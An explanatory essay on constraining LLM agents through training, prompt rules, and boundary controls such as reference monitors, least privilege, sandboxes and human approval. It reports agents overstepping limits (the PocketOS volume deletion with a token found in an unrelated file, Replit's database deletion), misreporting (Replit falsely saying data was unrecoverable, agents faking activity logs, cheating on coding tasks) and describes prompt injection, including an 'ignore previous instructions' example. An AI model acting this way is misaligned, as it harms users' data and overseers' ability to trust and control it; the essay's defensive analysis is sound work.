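*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful output mathematically as a set of responses. The paper acknowledges that nobody can list the whole set, and leaves an "oracle" to decide whether a response belongs to it. In practice, the oracle is a list of banned words, another trained network or a human moderator. Any proof about harmful output is therefore only as reliable as the oracle's judgement.

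Finding the rule in the parameters is also difficult, although interpretability has made progress. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, then turned to combinations of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that many of those combinations were vaguer than they had seemed. One that appeared to represent God might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God.

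More recent interpretability results are better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses work by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neuron signals in a 32-billion-parameter model have one main job. Mowshowitz considers this finding important but does not think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Even someone who knew the main job of each neuron would still be far from knowing what all of them will do together when a customer sends an unfamiliar complaint.

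The directions linked to emergent misalignment are perhaps the closest researchers have come to locating a broad disposition. But the disposition remained when the same researchers edited the model's parameters after training. Interpretability can still provide useful evidence, as when it showed that the zero for Sonnet 4.5 was misleading.

### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification means proving that a program has a given property for every input in a given range. Researchers have applied it to neural networks for years and compare their tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit.

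A typical problem concerns a network that recognises handwritten digits. The tool takes an image of, say, a 7 and considers every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. It must prove that the network labels them all as 7, or find one that the network labels differently.

Because the tool cannot try every image, it gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit and works out limits for the results of each layer. If the lowest possible score for 7 is higher than the highest possible score for any other digit, the proof is complete. If the limits are too wide to show this, the tool can split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

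The limits widen because the calculation discards information about how quantities are related. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the simplest version of the method gives limits of −0.2 and 0.2 for x − x, which is always zero. Better tools preserve many such relations, but the limits are still somewhat too wide, and the excess can build up from layer to layer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem. Even a successful proof may not hold in practice for cases very close to the limit, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds its results.

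Language makes the task much harder. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that text has no convenient equivalent of "all images within a small distance". Adding "not" can reverse a message's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The limits also become too loose to be useful as they pass through a language model's layers.

Current results are still limited. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof for a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The proof covers one behaviour, closing quotation marks, on a stated set of prompts. It applies to a specially constructed version of the model. The researchers also found a prompt outside the set for which the property failed.

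*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds that existing guarantees for large language models cover things such as the software around the model, a particular distribution of prompts or a record of the agent's actions, but not the worst-case behaviour of the network itself.

Nazeri and colleagues can prove a lower bound on a large model's chance of giving a harmful reply, but only for one prompt at a time. Their method searches for harmful replies and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. The true chance must be at least that total, if the oracle classifies the replies correctly. The shop would instead need proof that the chance is no higher than some small number for every complaint a customer might send.

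### What the impossibility arguments prove

The lack of a proof today does not mean that one is impossible. Some people argue that a proof is impossible, often citing Rice's theorem, from 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the number 240. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

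The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever print 240. To find out whether some program P finishes, they could write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then prints 240. The new program prints 240 exactly when P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

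Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers regularly prove things about particular programs, such as the shop's payment service.

A deployed model is also one particular program, with fixed parameters and a maximum length for its inputs and outputs. Nazeri and colleagues describe all possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. In principle, somebody could check every reply in the tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, but even short replies would create far too many branches for this to be practical.

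The problem is the amount of computation needed to check every case, which a clever proof might avoid by covering many cases at once, as the digit tools do. The theorem matters more for an agent that can run forever and store unlimited notes, but real products limit both.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of readable rules can fully describe a language model. If one could, it would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written rule program popular in the 1980s, but expert systems are weaker than language models.

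The expert systems that people managed to write were weaker, but that does not show that every possible set of rules would be. Cheng also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot fully explain itself. But the theorem concerns what formal systems of arithmetic can prove, and even a simple program can print a complete copy of its own code. In any case, the shop needs only a proof of one property, not a full explanation of the model, and people can often prove that a complicated machine stays within a limit without understanding everything it does.

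The standard formula that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. If the software samples from all tokens, every possible reply has some chance of appearing, so training alone cannot make a reply impossible. The chance of an unwanted reply may be as small as one in 10⁵⁰, which is negligible in practice, but nobody knows how to prove that it is this small for every prompt.

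### What a falling failure rate is worth

Trained-in rules can be very valuable even without a guarantee. Suppose the shop's agent handles a million conversations, and better training cuts the rate of $240 refund requests from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The number of bad requests would fall from about 1,000 to about 10, and if the payment service had no limit, the excess paid out would fall from about $140,000 to about $1,400.

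A check in the payment service would reduce this loss to zero, but no code can recognise every misleading promise or piece of bad advice. For rules about those, a lower failure rate may be the best result available. Cheng compares alignment to education, which people consider worthwhile even though it cannot eliminate crime, only reduce it.

Some researchers believe repeated improvement will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models advance. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, fears that much more powerful systems will arrive before developers have had enough time to do this.

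The disagreement depends partly on how much harm a failure would do. The shop can survive ten bad refunds and use them to improve the next model, but it can't undo a leak of every customer's address. People have also bypassed trained safeguards, and a failure rate measured on ordinary customers does not apply to someone trying to cause the failure. Even with ordinary customers, the rate can rise when the supplier retrains the model, as OpenAI found in April 2025, so the shop has to measure it again after every update.

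## Rules written into the prompt

The shop probably can't retrain the model it rents, so it writes its rules in the system prompt. It can add "never delete data" in a minute and change the wording the next day. The rule is then a few tokens in an input that may contain tens of thousands.

### How an instruction changes the output

The network calculates the probabilities for the next token by combining information from all the earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others through a mechanism called attention. The tokens of "never delete data" enter this calculation like any others. They usually make a deletion much less likely, but they can't rule it out.

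Suppose that, without the rule, an agent would respond to an error with a delete command in 5% of runs, or odds of 1 to 19. If the rule divides the odds by 150, the chance falls to 0.035%. The agent then reads a troubleshooting page that recommends deleting the storage and creating it again. This multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the chance to 1.7%, even though the rule is still in the prompt. Real influences don't combine this neatly, but the task, other instructions and later text can all offset a rule in the same way.

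A rule's wording also leaves some cases unclear. "Never delete data" may or may not cover overwriting a file or emptying a test database, and the other text the model is given affects which reading it acts on.

### Compliance as rules and text accumulate

Real system prompts contain many rules, and models follow them less reliably as the number grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that had to follow between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules set features such as the length and the closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked the essays. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule, with each figure based on 160 attempts.

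| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Some of this decline comes from multiplication. A model that follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently, will follow all of them in 45% of its answers (0.99⁸⁰). But the rules also seem to interfere with one another. If all rules were equally hard, Claude Sonnet 5's results would mean that it followed each one 98.6% of the time when given 20 rules but 96.5% when given 40. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message, when there were 160, improved Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7, so neither position is best for every model.

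Some instructions contradict each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested models with up to 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single instruction 96% of the time, but followed only 60% of its instructions when it had 20. GPT-5-mini dropped from 96% to 20%. In one case, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and broke four others by doing so, including one to use a heading.

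These figures overstate the problem because many of the random lists were impossible to satisfy. The JSON instruction contradicts nine others in the pool. About 91% of 20-instruction lists include it, and each of those lists contains at least seven contradictions. But models also failed on compatible pairs. For example, no answer had both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions. Having another model rewrite the list as an ordered checklist improved GPT-5-mini's result by 11 points but didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6.

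Models may follow a ban such as "never delete data" more often than these averages suggest. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models had to follow formatting rules while doing a demanding second task. Compliance with bans barely fell, while compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell by up to 50%. This makes sense because most text complies with a ban by default, but it is weak evidence about situations where the banned action looks like the obvious next step. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%.

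Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11% over 50 turns, and compliance with several rules at once fell by more than 38%. In Eliav's test of how well models recall facts from long texts, Claude Sonnet 5 answered almost every question correctly with texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, but only 67–87% with the longest texts, of about half a million tokens. The test measured recall, not compliance, but models may similarly miss a rule buried in a long text.

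### When a summary drops the rule

An agent's history can outgrow the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The software then has a model summarise the earlier text, discards the original and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can remove a rule altogether.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email and told it to ask before acting. Goldman (2026) reports that the agent had worked well in a test inbox for weeks but then deleted her real one. Yue had to run to her computer to stop it, according to the same report. She said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

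Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction to wait, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among those that lost it.

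Repeating the instruction straight after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One reason some sessions still had deletions is probably that a summary can also change the task. In an example from the paper, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails, which conflicted with the repeated rule.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a sharper split in tests of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. No model broke a rule while it was still in the text, but after compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and zero when the summary kept it. One rule, similar to the shop's refund limit, capped purchases at $100, and compaction raised violations of it by 43 percentage points. The average rise was 50 points for company policies like this one, but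 only 6 points for common safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often follow without being told.

The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. In a smaller test on three models, compaction caused no extra violations of rules in the system prompt, because the software left that prompt intact, but it raised violations of rules given by the user by 50 points. In such a system, the shop's refund limit would survive compaction, but a customer's request to leave another order alone might not.

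Coding agents show a similar pattern. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries of these sessions lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but those files don't record what it must not touch.

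The same team tested models on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The models were asked to keep constraints when they wrote summaries, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.5. The cheating began before the first summary, so losing the rules did not start it.

Software can copy important rules back into the text after each compaction. Chen did this using about 47 tokens and saw no violations in 189 runs, though the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. Even when a rule stays in the text, it only shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs.

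### Commands and data in the same text

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness on purpose by planting text where the model will read it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argues that this problem may never have a complete fix.

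SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless program pastes a customer's input directly into an SQL command, so a customer who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which leaves a gap for the input:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends the surname separately from the command, so the database treats whatever the customer types only as a surname to look up. The attack therefore fails even if nobody recognises it as an attack.

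A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because developers can reduce the risk but not remove it. Training and labelling outside text as data both make attacks harder. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" achieves little because attackers can reword them endlessly. He advises developers to limit what the system can do if an attack succeeds, and to reconsider using a model at all where the remaining risk is too high.

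An attacker may be able to remove a rule without getting the model to follow a new instruction. Chen planted text in tool results that led the summarising model to leave a legitimate rule out of its summary. One model resisted a fixed version of this attack, but its violation rate rose from 0% to 65% when Chen optimised the text against it.

### Training models to rank instructions

A network that lacks a built-in separation between instructions and data can still learn to treat them differently. Chat software marks each part of the text with its source, and developers train models to give some sources priority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. The software can stop outsiders from forging the markers, but it can't ensure that the network gives each marker the intended weight,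 because that depends on training.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a procedure. Let B be the set of responses that are still acceptable and C the set that satisfies the next source's instructions. Starting with the highest-ranked source, the procedure updates B like this:

```
if some response is in both B and C:  B becomes the overlap
otherwise:                            B stays as it was
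```

Suppose the developer allows refunds of up to $100 and a customer asks for a reply in Portuguese. These requirements are compatible, so B shrinks to replies in Portuguese with a refund of at most $100. If a courier's web page then contains an instruction to refund $240, no response in B satisfies it, so the procedure ignores the instruction.

The procedure settles conflicts, but an injected instruction might not conflict with anything. If the web page contained an instruction to refund $90, a model following the procedure would accept it. OpenAI also wants models to ignore malicious instructions in tool results, but to do that, a model has to recognise which instructions are malicious.

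Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN followed by a message meant to extract it. Another model wrote the attacks, tried them on the model in training and revised them when they failed. A short program graded each response, so the model could not earn rewards by persuading the grader. Some tasks involved a password that was not secret, which stopped the model from learning to refuse whenever a password came up.

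The average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people attacked the model and adapted their attempts to its replies, its resistance rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also scored near-perfectly on OpenAI's own prompt injection test, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who adapt. The training modestly reduced the model's performance in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

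This is a large improvement, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once 47% of the time. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that a model can still give a user's request more weight than the system instruction it contradicts. The training results are compatible with the NCSC's argument, because training makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't rule out a whole class of them, as a parameterised query does.

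### The PocketOS deletion

A rule in the prompt can also fail without an attacker. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had explicit safety rules from both Cursor and his own project. One banned destructive or irreversible git commands, which change a project's code history, unless the user asked for them.

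The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found login credentials that did not match. It responded by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

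A single request to Railway then deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups. Railway's software did not ask for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

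Railway later recovered all the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway already let users undo deletions made through its dashboard within 48 hours, and it extended this to deletions requested by programs. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the set-up process did not make the choice clear.

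The deletion probably happened on Friday 24 April, though some reports date it to 25 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's post to 25 April, and the post says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". It also describes 23 April as the day before the incident.

### The "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession, as did news outlets such as Financial Express, which ran the headline *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

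The reply is generated text, like everything else the agent wrote, and the model was likely to produce an apology listing broken rules whatever had caused the deletion. Crane could check parts of the reply against other records, such as whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The reply cannot confirm that the agent "guessed", because the model did not write it from a record of its earlier calculations.

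The agent may not have broken the rule about git commands, read strictly, because deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command. But the deletion plainly goes against the rule's purpose. Written rules often fail to cover cases they were meant to prevent.

A similar incident in July 2025 shows why an agent's reports need checking. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had repeatedly told it not to make changes. It deleted a live database anyway, then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

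### How often written rules fail

These cases show that an agent can take a destructive action despite written rules against it, and that one such action can do serious damage. Crane lists several other incidents in which Cursor's agent reportedly went against explicit instructions, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But these reports don't show how often this happens, because people rarely post about an agent that leaves a database alone, and many small deletions probably never become public.

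Calculating a rate from such reports requires knowing how many agents had similar access and rules. One deletion among 1,000 such agents would be alarming, while one among 10 million might compare well with human error, but the news story would look the same in both cases. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks was a simulation, but it is more informative about rates because it also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

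## Limits on what the system lets the model do

A rule in the prompt makes the model unlikely to request a $240 refund, but a boundary control can stop the payment even if the model requests it.

### One refund request at the boundary

Suppose the owner of the torn coat persuades the shop's agent to refund the full price. The request goes through six steps.

1. The model generates a tool call, `refund(order=48213, amount=240)`. So far this is only text.
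2. The program parses the text, turning it into named values that it can compare. It rejects a request that names an unknown tool, leaves out the order number or gives the amount as "the full price".
3. The program establishes who is asking and what they may do. It takes the customer's identity from the login session, not from the conversation, and looks up whether order 48213 belongs to that customer and whether the agent may issue refunds.
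4. The program compares the amount with the limits. It must be above zero and no more than $100.
5. The program pays the refund, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. Lu and Bengio add other options, such as asking the agent for a revised plan or switching to a safe fallback. If the program refuses, it sends the model a short explanation, so the agent can offer $100 instead.
6. The program logs the request, the decision and the result.

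If the check in step 4 tested only that a refund is at most $100, it would accept a refund of −$500, which some payment software might treat as a charge to the customer's card.

The log should include refused requests. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. The agent must not be able to alter the log. Lu and Bengio describe agents in an OpenAI evaluation that found ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another.

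### Why the check can give a guarantee

Let P be the set of permitted refunds, which here means refunds of up to $100 on the customer's own orders. The argument has two premises:

```
1. If the check accepts a request, the request is in P.
2. No refund happens unless the check has accepted it.
Therefore every refund that happens is in P.
```

Neither premise depends on the prompt, the training or the token probabilities, so the conclusion holds whatever the model generates, as long as the check is correct and nothing can bypass or change it.

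This idea dates from at least the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed that a malicious user might have a legitimate account, so keeping outsiders away would not be enough. The study recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

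Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking: it must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, met none of them. Testers had repeatedly broken into it, it suspended the hardware's memory checks during much of its work for users, and it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson also warned against relying on simulated attacks, arguing that a team of experts failing to break in doesn't show whether the system is secure.

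The study represents permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. The shop's could look like this:

| | Customer's own orders | Other customers' orders | Refunds | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Read | – | Up to $100 | – |
| Member of staff | Read, change | Read, change | Up to $500 | – |
| Backup program | Read | Read | – | Add |

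A reference monitor needs other safeguards to identify the user. If a thief logs in with a customer's password and requests a refund, the request will pass the ownership check.

### A million refunds

Suppose the agent issues a million refunds a year and breaks a rule in its prompt against refunds over $100 once in every 10,000. The shop can expect about 100 oversized refunds a year, with no limit on their size. If each one is for a $240 coat, the total excess over the $100 limit is $14,000. If the agent misplaces the decimal point in one of them and refunds $24,000, that mistake costs more than all the others together.

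A $100 cap in the payment service blocks any single refund above $100, but the agent can still refund $240 for the coat by requesting $100, $100 and $40. With a daily limit of $100 per customer, it could still make these refunds over three days. Capping the total refunded on each order at $100 prevents this.

The running total has to stay correct even when requests arrive together. If the agent sends two $100 requests for one order at the same moment, and the service checks both before recording either, the service will pay $200. Programmers prevent this by making the check and the update a single step that no other request can interrupt.

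The shop also needs a limit on total refunds in case the agent gets stuck in a loop. One $100 refund per second, each on a different order, would cost $8.64 million in a day. A million refunds a year at an average of $30 comes to about $82,000 a day. A daily limit of $120,000 would leave some room for busy days and stop the loop within 20 minutes. It could also block refunds to honest customers during a postal strike, so somebody at the shop has to be able to raise it.

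None of these limits stops the agent from paying small refunds that it shouldn't. If 2% of the million refunds are undeserved and average $40, they cost the shop $800,000, or 57 times the $14,000 in excess payments for coats. In an ordinary year, the shop might save more by using a model with better judgement than by adding the cap. The cap is mainly useful against rare mistakes that could cost far more.

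### Permissions no wider than the job

Many boundary checks rely on credentials, such as passwords or tokens, that a program presents with its requests. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for designing such checks. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces them for a university course. One of these principles, least privilege, is to give every program and user only the permissions they need for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake, even if it doesn't prevent the mistake.

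The PocketOS deletion was possible only because the agent's token had permission to delete storage volumes. Without that permission, the hosting company, Railway, would have refused the request, whatever the model generated.

The PocketOS agent found that token in an unrelated file, so least privilege has to apply to every credential an agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident at the company, in which an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other tokens. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding tool now hands control to the user after three refused actions in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long an agent can look for a way around a refusal.

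David C's account of prompt injection suggests that developers can judge whether an agent's permissions are narrow enough by imagining that an attacker has direct access to all the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing everything that nobody has explicitly allowed. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of bans tends to let something harmful through and may go unnoticed for a long time. The PocketOS agent's ban on destructive git commands had this kind of gap.

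### Whose authority the agent uses

A program can also misuse permissions it needs for its job. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, permission to write to the compiler's own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging information. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

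The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The compiler was using authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply to each file.

Hardy argues that checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files and could gain more. The operating system's rule for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's solution was a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

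The shop's agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. If it has access to every order, a customer who types a stranger's order number might get it to reveal the stranger's address. The shop can prevent this by giving the agent an access token at the start of each conversation that covers only that customer's orders. The database will then reject the request even if the model tries to look up the stranger's order.

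The token does not help if an instruction hidden in the courier's web page leads the agent to misuse the customer's own permissions, for example by cancelling an order the customer still wants. To prevent that, the system would have to track where the instruction came from.

### Typed actions in a business system

A typed action is a tool with a fixed set of fields, such as an order number and an amount in dollars. The shop's refund tool has no field for a bank account, so it can only return money to the card that paid for the coat. Other tools can run any command on a computer. A complete check on such a tool would have to work out what an arbitrary program will do, and Rice's theorem shows that no method can always do this. Stein's figures show agents moving towards general-purpose tools, for which precise checks are harder to write.

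Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested typed actions in a working business application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. Each action has a contract that specifies its input fields, the permission a user needs, the rules for valid input and the function that carries it out. To create a client, for example, the user must have permission, and the details must pass the same validation as when an employee enters them by hand. The application's usual code then creates the record, so the model never has direct access to the database.

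Before the model receives its list of actions, the software removes those the current user may not perform. If a permission check crashes, the action stays off the list. The software checks the permission again just before acting. An early version checked permissions only at the start of a session, so it missed later changes to a user's role. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 against relying on remembered permission checks for this reason.

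Sohail and Haider gave the system 25 tasks, most designed to provoke a failure. They ran each task once with all checks on and once without permission filtering, validation or user confirmation. They chose a relatively weak model, GPT-4o-mini, to show that safety did not depend on the model's quality.

| | Checks on | Checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions | 0 | 2 |
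| Tasks that needed a person's help | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | about 6 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

With these checks off, the application's own code still rejected three requests from users without permission and three that involved another workspace. It did not catch two actions on the wrong client. In one task, a user asked to change John's phone number. There were three clients called John, and the model picked one and reported success. The user had permission to make the change and the input was valid, so the application allowed it. With the checks on, the software listed the three Johns and changed nothing until the user chose one.

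Zero unsafe actions in 25 tasks is weak statistical evidence, because a true rate of about 11% would produce that result one time in 20. Sohail and Haider argue that permission checks do not need such statistics because the code enforces them every time. Their argument is reasonable if the code is correct, but it does not apply to ambiguous names. Even with the checks on, the system asked for clarification in only three of the four ambiguous cases.

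The checks also increased the number of completed tasks, which Sohail and Haider had not expected. Five of the six extra tasks involved ambiguous names or several steps. The multi-step tasks all failed when the software confirmed them automatically, within a hundredth of a second. Those failures may be specific to how their product runs without a pause, so the increase is weak evidence that confirmation improves an agent's work.

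The case that informative refusals help is stronger. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, the full system named the missing fields and the model asked the user for them. Without validation, the model received only a general error message and guessed at the missing details until its third attempt succeeded. Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, found a similar effect in small models on three programming tasks. Coded checks tested each answer and sent any errors back to the model for another try. This raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points and used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation.

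### Sandboxes

A programming agent has to run commands that nobody can list in advance, so typed actions would rule out much of its work. A sandbox instead limits what any command can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, in which the operating system lets commands change files only in the current project's directory. Commands can connect to the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks whether each site is allowed. Both limits also apply to any script or program a command starts.

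A sandbox needs to limit both network access and file access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send the user's secret keys to an attacker, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

Anthropic also offers a version of Claude Code that runs on remote servers and keeps the user's real credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent sends code to GitHub, a site where developers store code, it presents a limited credential to a proxy. The proxy checks the credential and confirms that the code is going to the permitted branch, or version, of the project. It then adds the real token and forwards the request. The agent never has the real token, so it cannot use the token for anything else.

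In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

The article's further claim that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" is too strong. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer. The agent's file-editing tools and its connections to outside services still run directly on the user's machine. In Anderson's terms, some of the agent's actions do not go through the check. Developers can isolate these actions too by running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer. Even then, an agent with network access may leak any data it can read, and an agent that can edit the project can damage it.

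### Reversible actions and separate backups

A system can also limit harm by making permitted actions reversible. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without a further check, because version control keeps earlier copies that the user can compare and restore. Similarly, the shop could hold each refund for a day before the money leaves its account, but it could not recall an email that contained a stranger's address.

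Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them too. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had separate copies. The shop's agent should therefore have no credential that can change or delete backups. If the shop backs up nightly, it could still lose up to a day's orders.

### When a person has to approve

The shop can send a decision to a person when no coded limit can settle it. The payment service would accept an undeserved $60 refund, but a member of staff who reads the complaint and looks at the photo can refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "prescript" for a rule that gives a person the chance to make such a judgement before access is allowed. They also recommend separation of privilege, in which an action requires two keys. Different people can hold the keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that a single mistake or deception is not enough to cause harm.

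This protection is much weaker if the second person approves requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission. An earlier article from the company put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so these rates do not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely. However, they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

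Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the shop's staff were equally inattentive, they would approve about 86 of every 100 bad refunds.

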